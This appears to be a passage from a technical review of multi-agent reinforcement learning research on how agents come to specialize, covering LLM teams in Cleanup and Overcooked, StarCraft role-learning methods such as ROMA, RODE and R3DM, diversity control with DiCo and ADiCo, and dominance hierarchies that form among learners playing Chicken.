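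| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapters, menu | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |
| One shared adapter, menu | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Private adapters, free-form actions | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Private adapters, basic actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No training, menu | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |

A shared adapter was nearly as good as private ones in Commons Harvest, where all agents can do the same thing, but failed in Cleanup. Mao and Perrault conclude that private adapters help because they allow different roles, not because they add capacity. The Overcooked result fits this explanation less well. A single cook can do the whole job there, so the team doesn't need two roles, yet the shared adapter delivered only a third as many soups as private ones.

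Private adapters alone did not produce stable roles. In the free-form version, agents could take the same kinds of larger action but had to write out the action and its target instead of choosing from a menu. All seven agents ate apples, and which agent ate the most changed from game to game. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47.66.

The menu affects whether roles form, even though it doesn't mention them. Mao and Perrault suggest that it makes roles easier to learn because each choice is one of a few clearly defined actions. If agent 0 cleans in a high-scoring game, training can directly make "clean" more likely. In the free-form version, training spreads the same lesson over many possible combinations of actions and coordinates, and many of the actions the model writes are impossible or have no effect.

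All of these comparisons used a single training seed and a slightly earlier version of the menu, with rules selected by hand. The gap between 93.25 and 0.10 is very large, but the shared adapter might have done better with another seed.

Mao and Perrault tested the full method more widely, on four models with five seeds each. Qwen3-4B was fairly consistent, averaging 92.85 apples with a standard deviation of 13.23. The other three averaged between 60 and 106, with standard deviations of 39 to 51, so some teams did far better than others. Mao and Perrault checked which agent did what on only one seed, so we don't know whether the weaker teams failed to form roles or formed a bad mix, such as too many cleaners. All the models were small, with at most about four billion parameters, and a larger one might be better at keeping several roles apart with shared weights.

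Cleaning can also become concentrated in a few agents without any joint training. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five current language models play a harder version of Cleanup five times in a row, with each agent seeing only its own score. In nearly all teams, fewer agents cleaned over the five trials. For several models, total cleaning and scores also fell, which points to free-riding rather than useful specialization. When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

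### When one partner waits

Sharing the reward removes the incentive to free-ride, but it can make an agent idle for a different reason. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent that is still experimenting tends to get in its way and lower the team's score, so training discourages the second agent from trying. Their example is two footballers who share a reward for goals. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

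Sharing weights can prevent this. In one of their games, Fetch, two agents carry objects back through a narrow corridor. The lazy agent problem appeared when the agents had separate networks, but agents with shared weights and a label for each agent's role learned the task perfectly. The agents in Fetch take turns doing the same work, so whatever one learns is also useful to the other. The shared adapter failed in Cleanup, where agents need to do different work.

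Mao and Perrault found that one partner seemed idle in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can reach everything needed for a soup. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. The other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither put anything on a counter for its partner.

When they tested each agent alone, however, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so both had learned the whole job. The waiting agent could cook but mostly didn't, whereas under Sunehag and colleagues' explanation we would expect a lazy agent never to have learned. This was behavioural specialization without capability specialization. Someone who observed the agents only as a pair would have underestimated what the waiting agent could do.

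The two agents may also have shared the work more evenly than it appears. Together they averaged 6.80 soups, more than either delivered alone and slightly more than the two solo results combined, so both must have contributed. The 72% figure is a share of choices rather than of time, and each wait may have been brief. Mao and Perrault also don't report the spread of the solo results, so the difference between 4 and 2 may not mean much.

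In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter, the trained pair averaged 7.57 soups and each agent delivered none alone. Mao and Perrault present this as evidence of real coordination. The pair's score supports that, but any cook working alone in this layout would deliver none. Because the layout makes the cooks depend on each other, either one can halt soup production by stopping work.

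Mao and Perrault report no solo tests for Cleanup, although a test would be more informative there because one agent can walk between the river and the orchard. The cleaners can probably eat apples, since even the untrained model, given a menu, collected about 77 apples per game in Commons Harvest. Placing a cleaner in the orchard beside a clean river could test this.

### Reward as a measure of cooperation

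Agents in Cleanup divided the labour when they earned a high team score, but agents in Asymmetric Advantages earned one without ever handing each other anything. Mao and Perrault conclude that developers have to look at behaviour as well as reward to judge cooperation.

Commons Harvest shows that reward can also understate a change in behavior. Untrained agents had eaten all six patches bare by about step 200 of 400, while trained agents kept an average of 2.5 patches alive to the end. Roughly two of the trained agents harvested while the others waited. Waiting was useful here because it left apples on the trees so the patches could regrow. The number of apples rose from about 77 to 98. Mao and Perrault call this nearly flat, which understates a 28% increase, but the apple count alone does not show that the agents had stopped destroying their food supply.

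Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, reached a similar conclusion with conventional reinforcement learners and human partners. They counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. They called an exchange constructive only if it contributed to a finished soup and the players weren't just passing the object back and forth.

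In Forced Coordination, teams with more constructive exchanges earned more, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where exchanges help but aren't necessary, the correlation was only 0.19. Agents playing with copies of themselves there earned 120 points under each of two training methods, but one pair averaged about 10 constructive exchanges and the other fewer than 2.

The human partners often tried to start an exchange. The agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of these attempts in Counter Circuit, depending on the training method, and about 40% in Forced Coordination. Agents that had learned to manage without their partners were evidently poor at noticing or using help.

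Biswas and colleagues then added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward. In preliminary experiments with three training methods, these exchanges increased and the agents' task reward stayed about the same. Designers can therefore train agents to rely on each other more, even where the task doesn't require it. Doing so may not always be wise, because a cook that can finish a soup alone is less likely to get stuck when its partner stops.

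## Training objectives that create, limit or set role differences

The private adapters in Cleanup allowed agents to develop different roles, but how those roles formed depended on chance. Other researchers have tried to build role differences into the training method, and many have tested their ideas on battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a Marine, and sees only what is nearby. It can move in four directions, stop, do nothing or attack a particular enemy, so against 24 enemies it has 30 possible actions. The whole team gets the same reward, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

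In some battles, the units' abilities largely determine their roles. In MMM2, for example, a Medivac that can heal injured units fights alongside two Marauders and seven Marines against a slightly larger army. In another battle, ten Marines with identical abilities face eleven, so any lasting difference between the ten has to come from training or from their situation in the battle.

### Why shared weights make agents alike

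Most of the StarCraft methods build on QMIX, a 2018 algorithm. All agents share one network, which estimates the value of each action from what an agent has seen and done so far. During training, a second network combines the agents' estimates into one for the whole team, and the algorithm uses the team's reward to correct both networks. In battle, each agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

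Agents learn faster when they share a network. QMIX agents learned more slowly when Wang and colleagues gave each one its own. But ten StarCraft Marines who start a battle side by side see nearly the same things, so a shared network assigns nearly the same values to their actions. If one of them does well by retreating, training raises the value of retreating for all ten.

Agents with shared weights can still behave differently if they see different things. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* reports a test in which two agents had to cover two goals. When the agents couldn't sense each other, those with shared weights did worse than those with separate weights. This disadvantage shrank as the sensors' range increased, because each agent could see where its teammate was and head for the other goal. However, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling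 Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that relying on observations to make shared-weight agents behave differently can fail when those observations are noisy.

### Roles that fit an agent's behaviour

Wang and colleagues proposed ROMA to address their pin-factory problem. It keeps the shared networks but adds a role between observing and acting. At each step, one network turns an agent's current observation into a probability distribution, and three numbers drawn from it form the agent's role. A second network turns these numbers into the weights of that agent's policy. Agents with similar roles therefore have similar policies and learn from each other's experience, while agents with different roles can act differently.

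This design doesn't produce useful roles by itself. An agent's role could change at every step, or all agents could end up with the same one. ROMA therefore adds two terms to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = L(reward) + λ₁ × L(identifiable) + λ₂ × L(specialized)

The λs set the weight of each term. For L(identifiable), another network estimates an agent's role from its history of observations and actions. The loss is the gap between this estimate and the actual role, so training favours roles that fit an agent's behaviour over time. A role that changes at every step would be hard to infer from a history.

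L(specialized) compares the agents in pairs, using two scores between 0 and 1. The score s is higher when one agent's history fits the other's role, and d is higher when the two histories differ, as judged by a network that learns alongside the others. Training pushes every pair towards

s + d ≥ 1

while keeping the d scores as low as possible overall. Two Marines with s = 0.9 need a d of only 0.1, but if s is 0.1, d has to reach 0.9. A pair can share a role or behave differently, but training discourages them from having different roles and doing the same thing. Because high d scores are costly, it also keeps the number of distinct roles small.

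In the battle of ten Marines against eleven, the roles kept changing. At first they depended on position, which helped the Marines form an arc so that more of them could fire at once. By the eighth step they depended on health, and the healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while the others backed away. Unlike castes, these roles lasted only as long as a Marine's situation did.

In MMM2, the roles matched the unit types. The average d score was 0.96 for units of different types and 0.08 for units of the same type, so training mostly recovered a distinction already in the game. After six million steps, the Medivac had its own role and the team had begun to win. Over the next four million steps, the roles of Marines and Marauders separated too, and the win rate rose further.

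Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization drove the improvement. The timing alone can't establish this, since a team that fights better for other reasons also gives a Medivac more chances to heal. Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the method, are stronger evidence:

- Without either role term, ROMA never won MMM2, and it did worse than plain QMIX on two of three maps.
- With only the identifiability term, it did slightly better. The specialization term accounted for more of the gain.
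- QMIX with about as many weights as ROMA still did worse than ROMA, so the larger network doesn't explain the result.

The two terms clearly caused the gain, and a role variable without them did worse than having no roles. But the terms also give the networks extra things to learn, which may help for reasons unrelated to roles. A more direct test of whether the roles matter would be to give a trained Marine another Marine's role numbers mid-battle and see whether the team starts to lose.

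### Roles as limited sets of actions

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, define a role by the actions it allows. Their method has three steps:

1. For the first 50,000 time steps, out of about two million, a network learns to predict the effects of actions. Given an agent's observation and everyone's actions, it predicts what the agent will observe next and what reward the team will get. It represents each action as a list of numbers, and actions with similar effects get similar lists.
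2. A clustering algorithm groups the actions by these lists. Each group becomes a role and stays fixed from then on.
3. At regular intervals, a selector network gives each agent a role based on what the agent has seen and done. Until the next choice, the agent can use only that role's actions.

In a battle called Corridor, six Zealot units face 24 Zerglings. The 30 actions fell into three main groups: attacks, moves towards the enemy (north and east) and moves away from it (south and west). A Zealot in the attacking role only has to choose a target. In another battle, the enemy had two types of unit, and attacks on each type formed a separate group.

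RODE beat all the methods it was compared with, including ROMA, on 10 of 14 maps, by at least 1/32 in median win rate. These 10 included all nine harder maps. On the five easy maps, it usually learned more slowly, perhaps because those maps need less exploration.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of RODE mattered on the three hardest maps. When they grouped the actions at random, RODE did no better than QMIX. When they kept the selector but let every role use every action, with conventional policy networks, it did about as well as QMIX. The advantage therefore came from restricting agents to actions with similar effects.

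This is only weak evidence for division of labour. All six Zealots could take the attacking role at once and still learn faster, because each would have fewer actions to try. RODE may have helped by simplifying the choice of action, much as the menus in Cleanup did.

A role in RODE limits what an agent can do. For example, a Zealot in a retreating role cannot attack. But the limit lasts only until the next choice of role, and any agent can take any role. The roles belong to the shared networks, not to particular agents. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with a transfer test, using policies trained on Corridor in larger battles without further training. With three times as many agents, the team still won half its games.

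RODE's results also depend on settings the designer must choose, such as the number of groups. Zeng, Peng and Li (2023), in *Effective and Stable Role-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration by Structural Information Principles*, replaced the clustering step with one that arranges actions in a tree and finds the groups without such tuning. Compared with the best existing methods, this raised the average win rate by 0.17% on easy maps, 6.08% on hard ones and 3.24% on the hardest. Reliability improved more, with the deviation in win rates falling by 66% on the hardest maps.

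### Rewarding agents for following their roles

By 2025, ROMA and RODE were no longer the leading methods. In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) compared their method with QMIX and five newer alternatives. They argue that earlier methods assign an agent's role based only on its past. For example, if two drones start side by side and two buildings are on fire, the drones' histories are almost identical, so they get the same role and fly to the same fire.

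R3DM first derives roles from histories, using an existing method called ACORM, which groups agents that have behaved alike. It then adds a bonus to the team's reward for behaviour that depends on the role:

training reward = team reward + α × bonus

One part of the bonus compares an agent's action probabilities with the average across all the roles in the team, given the same history. Suppose two roles are equally common, and after some history one attacks 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average is 50%, and each role is 0.53 away from it on the scale used for the JSD. Averaging this part of the bonus over the two roles gives the JSD between them. R3DM therefore trains agents to increase much the same quantity that Mieczkowski and colleagues only measured. Because the comparison holds the history fixed, agents can't earn this part of the bonus just by standing in different places.

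The other part rewards an agent when its role helps predict its next observation. Two networks make this prediction, but only one receives the role. The bonus grows with how much the role improves the prediction.

Goel and colleagues tested R3DM on six of the harder StarCraft maps and on a newer version of the benchmark that randomizes unit types and starting positions. R3DM's win rates were up to 20% higher than those of earlier methods, but it only matched ACORM in two of the newer version's five-against-five battles. No method learned very well in battles of ten units against eleven.

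In one closely examined battle, the ACORM agents started with different roles but were all attacking together by step 20. With R3DM, one agent lured three enemies away while the others split into two groups and defeated the rest. The R3DM agents clearly divided the labour, but an example chosen for illustration doesn't show how often this happened.

The ablations suggest that the bonus contributed most to R3DM's results. Without it, R3DM is the same as ACORM, which did worse. A version with the bonus but without ACORM's way of learning roles scored between ACORM and the full R3DM. Teams with two to eight roles ended up about equally good, although those with three learned fastest.

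R3DM's bonus also encourages agents to try more varied behaviour, so some of the gain may come from better exploration rather than from the roles the team ends up with. The bonus covers only one step into the future, because extending it to five or ten steps made the results worse, probably through accumulated prediction errors.

Rewarding agents only for being different from one another didn't help much. R3DM did better than CDS, a competing method that rewards each agent for having a history distinct from the others'. Goel and colleagues attribute this to CDS producing fragmented behaviour that made coordination harder.

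### Setting the amount of difference directly

ROMA and R3DM encourage differences, but DiCo (short for "Diversity Control") also lets the designer decide how large those differences should be. It needs actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push in each direction, so it doesn't apply to StarCraft, where agents choose from a list of separate actions. Bettini and colleagues, who developed DiCo, tested it on simulated robots instead.

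DiCo controls a team's System Neural Diversity (SND). For each observation o, an agent's policy gives a mean action μ and a spread σ, from which the computer draws the actual action. The distance between agents i and j is

W = √(|μᵢ − μⱼ|² + |σᵢ − σⱼ|²)

SND is the average of W over all pairs of agents and all observations. With n agents and |O| observations, that is

SND = 2 / [n(n − 1)|O|] × Σ W

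DiCo builds each agent's policy from two parts. A network with shared weights proposes an action for everyone, and each agent's own network adds a deviation. DiCo then multiplies every deviation by the same factor:

action of agent i = shared action + (target SND / current SND) × deviation of agent i

Here "current SND" means the SND of the deviations before scaling. Suppose the shared network outputs a push of 0.5, agent A's deviation is +0.3 and agent B's is −0.1. Without scaling, their actions would be 0.8 and 0.4, which are 0.4 apart. If the target is 0.1, the scaling factor is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The deviations shrink to +0.075 and −0.025, so the actions become 0.575 and 0.475, which are 0.1 apart.

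This works whatever the networks learn. The shared action cancels out when we compare two agents, so multiplying all deviations by 0.25 multiplies every distance by 0.25. A target of 0 removes the deviations and leaves ordinary weight sharing. DiCo leaves the training objective unchanged, whereas ROMA adds terms to the loss and R3DM adds a bonus to the reward.

The target sets the average difference between agents across observations, so the agents can still learn where to differ. In one task, two robots each had to reach their own goal. With a target of 0, both stopped halfway between the goals. With higher targets, they learned to differ most in the area between the goals, where they had to go in opposite directions, and to act alike where both goals were in the same direction.

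In a game of tag, two chasers earned a shared reward for touching a third agent. Without an SND target, their SND settled at about 0.3 and both ran straight at the evader. With a target of 0.6, they earned almost twice as much reward and used tactics familiar from ball games, such as marking the evader closely, trapping it between them and spreading out to cut it off. The evader had stopped learning early in training, so these tactics might work less well against an opponent that adapts.

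A higher SND target also helped when four agents searched for food. Two of the unconstrained agents sometimes went after the same item, while agents with a high target learned to split up. In another task, where agents moved an object together, training improved when SND was kept lower than the agents would have reached on their own.

### What a diversity target leaves open

In the tag experiment, Bettini and colleagues set the target at 0.6, but the agents developed their tactics during training. Somebody who knew only the target could not have predicted those tactics, let alone judged whether they were safe.

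The target also does not determine which agent takes which role. If A and B swap policies, every distance stays the same, so the SND does not change. To make A the blocker, a designer would need something else, such as an asymmetric layout.

SND can hide how few agents fill a role. Suppose each agent in a team of four chooses a number. If three choose 0 and one chooses 1, three of the six pairs are 1 apart, so the SND is 0.5. If two choose 0 and two choose 0.75, four of the six pairs are 0.75 apart, so the SND is also 0.5. Only the second team has a spare agent for each role. *System Neural Diversity* (2023), which introduced the measure, acknowledges that reducing behaviour to one number inevitably loses a lot of information.

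Bettini and colleagues suggest that an upper limit on SND could stop agents from straying too far from a strategy known to be safe. This works only if the shared policy is the safe strategy, and DiCo doesn't restrict what the shared policy learns. Four agents that all do the same harmful thing have an SND of 0. SND is also an average, so agents could stay under the limit by being almost identical most of the time, yet be very different in a few rare situations.

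Later work has refined DiCo without changing this. *Structured Diversity Control* (2025) adapts the measure to teams made up of groups and can still hold it at chosen targets between 0.3 and 0.9. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Jerath, 2026) addresses the most practical problem, that the designer has to know the right target.

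Their method, ADiCo, searches for the target during training. It moves the target slightly up and down in a regular wave, trains the team, and measures the team's average reward over 200 episodes. ADiCo then raises the centre of the wave if reward tends to be higher when the target is higher, and lowers the centre if reward tends to be lower.

When three robots had three separate goals, the SND rose to about 1.2 or 1.3. With two goals it settled near 0.8, and with one goal near 0. The three-goal team ended up at about the same SND whether it started from 0, 0.5 or 1.0. ADiCo did about as well as DiCo with the best of nine fixed targets, or better, and each of those targets needed a separate training run.

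A second task suggests that agents don't always find the right amount of difference. Three robots had to balance a load on a platform, and they did best when they acted alike. Without a target level of difference, they grew more different during training while their reward fell, and with the heaviest load their performance collapsed. Specialization also accompanied worse results in the larger Overcooked kitchens.

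ADiCo still controls only one number for the whole team, and Patel and Jerath note that it can settle on a target that is better than nearby targets but not the best overall. It also searches for whatever earns the most reward, so nothing in the method steers the team away from an unsafe division of labour if that earns more than a safe one.

### When difference pays

ADiCo uses trial and error to find whether differences between agents help, but a designer can sometimes tell from the reward alone. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* separates the rule for scoring each task from the rule for combining the scores, and shows that whether differences help depends on whether each rule favours even or uneven inputs.

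The way a task's score combines agents' efforts can determine whether they score higher by specializing. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. If a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts, the agents score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 on each task when both split their effort evenly, and 1 on each when they specialize in different tasks. If the score uses square roots instead of squares, splitting evenly scores about 1.41 on each task, while specializing still scores 1.

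Amir, Bettini and Prorok, who developed the theory, prove that specialists cannot beat the best team of identical agents when every task's score rises or stays the same as effort is spread more evenly across agents. Giving every agent in any team of specialists the team's average plan keeps the total effort on each task the same but spreads it evenly, so no score can fall.

When task scores favour uneven effort, specialists usually do better than identical agents, but not always. If each agent has one unit of effort and a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts put into it, two identical agents could both put everything into one task and score 2 on it and 0 on the other. Two specialists, each working on a different task, would score 1 on both. If the team's reward is the sum of the scores, both pairs get 2. If the reward is the lower score, the identical pair gets 0 and the specialists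 get 1. Role differences therefore help most when one agent's full attention is enough for a task but the team needs every task done.

The researchers tested this by training teams whose agents shared weights and teams whose agents had separate weights, then subtracting the shared-weight teams' reward from the separate-weight teams' reward. The tasks were tag, in which two chasers pursued two evaders, and football, in which two agents had to deal with the ball and an opponent.

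| Score for each task | How scores combine | Gain in tag | Gain in football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent's effort | Lowest score | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Best agent's effort | Average score | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Average effort | Lowest score | 1.68 | not tested |
| Average effort | Average score | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Lowest effort | Lowest score | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The theory predicted a gain in the first three rows for tag and in the first two for football. The third-row prediction for tag depends on a chaser either catching an evader or not. If agents could divide their effort freely, they could average it and specialists would be unnecessary. The gain of 0.36 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across runs.

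In some other tests, agents with separate weights did worse than agents with shared weights, even though the theory predicted they would do equally well. The best strategy in those tests was for all agents to do the same thing, and agents with separate weights took longer to learn it. This is another reason not to separate weights unless the task requires it.

A designer can also use the theory to choose a reward that encourages or discourages roles. The HetGPS algorithm adjusts the reward while teams of identical agents and teams of agents that can differ train, to widen the performance gap between them. It arrived at the kind of reward the theory predicts will do this, even when it started from the opposite kind. Running it to narrow the gap should find rewards under which identical agents do just as well.

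The theory assumes that agents have equal abilities, and it covers only the effects of the reward. But in Overcooked, a narrow passage or a single pot can make specialists worthwhile without any change to the reward. Amir and colleagues leave open how such features interact with the reward. The theory also predicts what the best possible teams would gain, but actual learners may fall short, especially in large teams.

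### Specialists in large populations

Specialization could be most useful in large groups. ROMA's advantage over its own stripped-down versions was bigger on maps with more than ten agents. But in large groups, producing specialists takes a lot of computation, and so does measuring how different they are. SND compares every pair of agents, which means 45 comparisons per observation for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. *Graph-SND* (2026) compares only some of the pairs, and DiCo can still use the result as its diversity measure.

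*Breaking the Mold* (Juang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied populations of 8 and 50 agents in *Naruto Mobile*, a fighting game with over 300 characters. The agents fight one against one, so they don't divide a job as a team. But their characters have different skills, and a policy shared by the whole population may not make full use of those skills.

In the first stage of the method, all agents train with one shared network, which takes as input the identity of the agent it is controlling. In the second, each agent gets its own policy and trains against the shared one to find ways to beat it using that agent's particular character.

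In a group of eight, the specialists won 13.2% more than agents trained with an earlier shared-network method, and seven of the eight improved. A second comparison covered 16 agents from the two populations, of which 14 improved and two got worse. The average distance between agents' patterns of skill use rose 14.9%, from 0.92 to 1.06. The specialists also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of their higher win rates.

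Juang and colleagues acknowledge that learning a separate policy for each agent takes considerable time in large populations, and suggest training small groups of similar agents together. RODE goes further by learning one policy per role and letting any agent take any role, so a team of 18 Zealots needs no more policies than a team of six. As a result, RODE's agents specialize in what they do at a given moment, but they all have the same abilities.

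## Pecking orders: reinforcement learners that sort themselves into ranks

Most of the teams described so far shared a reward, so every member could gain from dividing the work. Agents that compete can also develop stable roles, in which one habitually takes a contested resource and the other gives it up. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 groups of six identical learners on a very simple game of conflict. Every group formed a dominance hierarchy, but hardly any two groups formed the same one.

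### A game about giving way

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Rachum and colleagues call swerving "dove" and driving on "hawk". An agent's reward depends on both choices:

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

In Chicken Coop, their version for six agents, the agents form three random pairs in each episode, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5, and not what happened in earlier rounds, so whatever it has learned about an opponent must be in its network's weights. Each agent has its own network, and all six use the same standard learning algorithm, with no extra reward for rank or cooperation.

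### Why one agent in each pair yields

Suppose agent B plays hawk with probability p. Agent A can then expect:

- from hawk: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p
- from dove: 0(1 − p) − 2p = −2p

If B plays hawk with probability p, A earns 5 − 13p more on average from hawk than from dove, so A should play hawk only if p is below 5/13, or about 38%. If B always plays dove, A should play hawk and earn 5 instead of 0. If B always plays hawk, A should play dove and lose 2 instead of 10. Both hawk-dove outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Two doves are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 5 by switching to hawk.

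In a third equilibrium, both agents play hawk 38% of the time and lose 0.77 per round on average. This equilibrium is unstable because if A starts to play hawk slightly more often, B does better by yielding, and the more B yields, the more A gains from playing hawk.

Under the same formula, small differences between the agents tend to grow. Each agent's gain from playing hawk falls as the other plays hawk more, so the agent that already plays hawk more often has the stronger incentive to do so. Two untrained agents that each play hawk half the time would both start by learning to play dove, since hawk loses 2.5 per round and dove loses 1. But the one that learns this more slowly is likely to end up as the hawk.

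With these payoffs, a hawk and a dove also earn the most in total, with 3 points compared with 0 for two doves and −20 for two hawks. The agent that yields would still earn more if both played dove.

### How far chance explains the rankings

Rachum and colleagues define agent A as dominating agent B if A's share of hawk choices in their encounters exceeds B's by more than 0.55. In most groups of six agents, the relationships among the 15 pairs formed a linear ranking, with one agent dominating the other five, a second dominating the remaining four, and so on. A few hierarchies contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

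The 300 groups produced 248 distinct hierarchies, 17 of which contained cycles. Most hierarchies appeared in only one group, and the most common appeared in three. The researchers call the choice of hierarchy arbitrary but don't compare these counts with what chance would produce, though we can.

Six agents can form a line in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. The paper doesn't say how many groups had cycles, but since there are more than 32,000 possible hierarchies with cycles, the 17 probably came from about 17 groups. That leaves about 283 groups with a line. If each of these drew its order at random, the expected number of distinct orders would be

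720 × [1 − (719/720)²⁸³] ≈ 234

where the square bracket is the probability that a particular order turns up at least once. The actual number was 248 − 17 = 231. Random draws would typically miss 234 by about five in either direction, so the match is close. Chance would also produce about five orders that appear exactly three times, so the repeats in the data don't suggest a favourite either.

But this test can miss a moderate bias. If agent 0 came first in half of all groups, we would expect only about 209 distinct orders, which the data rule out. If it came first in 30% of groups, instead of the 17% expected by chance, we would expect about 230, which is indistinguishable from the actual result. To detect such a bias, we would need to know how often each agent number held each rank.

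An engineer who has studied one trained group can be about 94% sure that the next will form a linear pecking order. But if ranks are random, the engineer has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the top agent and a one-in-720 chance of guessing the whole order.

A group that has already settled is easier to predict, at least at the low learning rate used here. In preliminary experiments with higher rates, agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another. Once training stops, the ranks cannot change, because each agent's policy depends only on its opponent's number.

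### Why the ranks form a line

If each of the fifteen pairs in a group settled its relationship independently, as if by coin toss, lines would be rare. Only 720 of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes are lines, so we would expect about seven lines among 300 groups, but there were 283. An agent's relationships with different opponents must therefore be connected.

A likely explanation is that each agent uses one network against all five opponents. When it learns to play hawk against one of them, the change in its weights probably makes it more hawkish towards the others too. Animals often show a similar pattern, which biologists call the winner effect. As *Game theory in biology* defines it, winning a contest makes an animal more likely to beat opponents it has never met. The loser effect is the reverse.

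*A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) shows how such effects can rank individuals that start out equal. In the model, an individual's chance of winning a fight is its own strength divided by the two fighters' combined strength. If a win adds 20% to strength and a loss removes 20%, two fighters who each start with a strength of 1 have strengths of 1.2 and 0.8 after one fight, and the winner has a 60% chance of winning the next. The paper also reviews earlier simulations, in which the winner effect alone produced a linear hierarchy, while the loser effect alone made only the top rank clear.

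Rachum and colleagues discuss these effects in animals but don't test whether they explain the lines in Chicken Coop. One test would be to give each agent a separate set of weights for each opponent. If these effects do explain the lines, most groups should then develop cycles.

The researchers also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the same process operates in both.

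### When agents can't recognize each other

To test whether the hierarchy depends on recognition, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They varied how often this happened from never to always, in steps of 10%, and trained ten groups at each level. The more reliably agents could identify their opponents, the more their hawk shares differed within pairs, which means they formed dominance relationships to a greater degree.

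An agent that can't tell its opponents apart can't dominate one and yield to another. This rules out the middle ranks, but a group could still split into agents that always play hawk and agents that always play dove. With the payoffs above, a split of two hawks and four doves would be stable. Each hawk would meet the other hawk in 20% of its rounds, which is below the 38% threshold, so it would earn more by playing hawk. Each dove would meet a hawk in 40% of its rounds, just above the threshold, so it would earn more by yielding.

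*Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2022) found splits of this kind in simulated groups of 99 identical learners that didn't recognize each other. The split developed fastest when each agent had few neighbours to play against and learned quickly. A designer who hides agents' identities from each other may therefore prevent a full ranking but still end up with some agents that always take and others that always yield.

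The number of opponents an agent can recognize may also affect the shape of a hierarchy. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies* (Huang and Wu, 2021) mathematically analyses a similar game in which agents can remember only a limited number of others. When they can remember enough others, a linear hierarchy gives the group its highest total reward. When each agent can remember only one other, a small group does best if everyone yields to a single despot, with no ranks among the rest. The model assumes a convention about who should yield to whom, so it doesn't explain how learners would arrive at either arrangement.

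### Passing a ranking on to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues then tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. They took ten trained groups, kept up to four randomly chosen agents from each, and replaced the others with untrained ones. Each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. After training the newcomers, the researchers compared the newcomers' relationships with one another to those among the agents they had replaced. They did this 30 times for each combination of group and number of agents kept.

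Chance alone would preserve half of these relationships. With two veterans and four newcomers, the median was 80%.

The veterans enforce their own part of the old order by playing hawk against every number they used to dominate, so a newcomer with one of those numbers loses 10 points whenever it plays hawk too. But this doesn't directly teach the newcomers how to treat each other, which is what the 80% measures.

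The spillover within each network could also explain this. Suppose the old order was A, B, C, D, E, F, and newcomers replace all but B and D. Both veterans yield to the new A. B acts as a hawk toward the new C and D acts as a dove, while both act as hawks toward the new E and F. If newcomers become more hawkish the more veterans yield to them, A will dominate C, and C will dominate E and F. Only the relationship between E and F is left to chance. Over all possible positions of the two veterans, this rule would preserve a median of five of the six relationships among newcomers, or 83%. That is close to the actual result, though it doesn't prove that the agents learned this way.

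The experimenters describe training only the newcomers. If the veterans' policies were frozen, they would have kept enforcing the old order no matter how much reward they lost by doing so. Veterans that were still learning might have enforced it less effectively.

Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could teach a third group, and so on indefinitely. But the original order would probably fade. If each handover preserved 80% of relationships and the errors were independent, about 68% would match the original after two handovers and 61% after three.

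### What the top agent gains

In a settled group, an agent earns 5 points from each opponent it dominates and loses 2 to each one that dominates it. Since it meets all five equally often, its average reward depends only on its rank:

| Rank | Opponents it dominates | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

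These averages are calculated from the payoffs, assuming that dominant agents always play hawk and subordinates always play dove. The group earns a total of 9 points per episode, compared with 0 if all six played dove. The two lowest-ranked agents would do better if all six played dove, but neither can bring that about by changing only its own behaviour.

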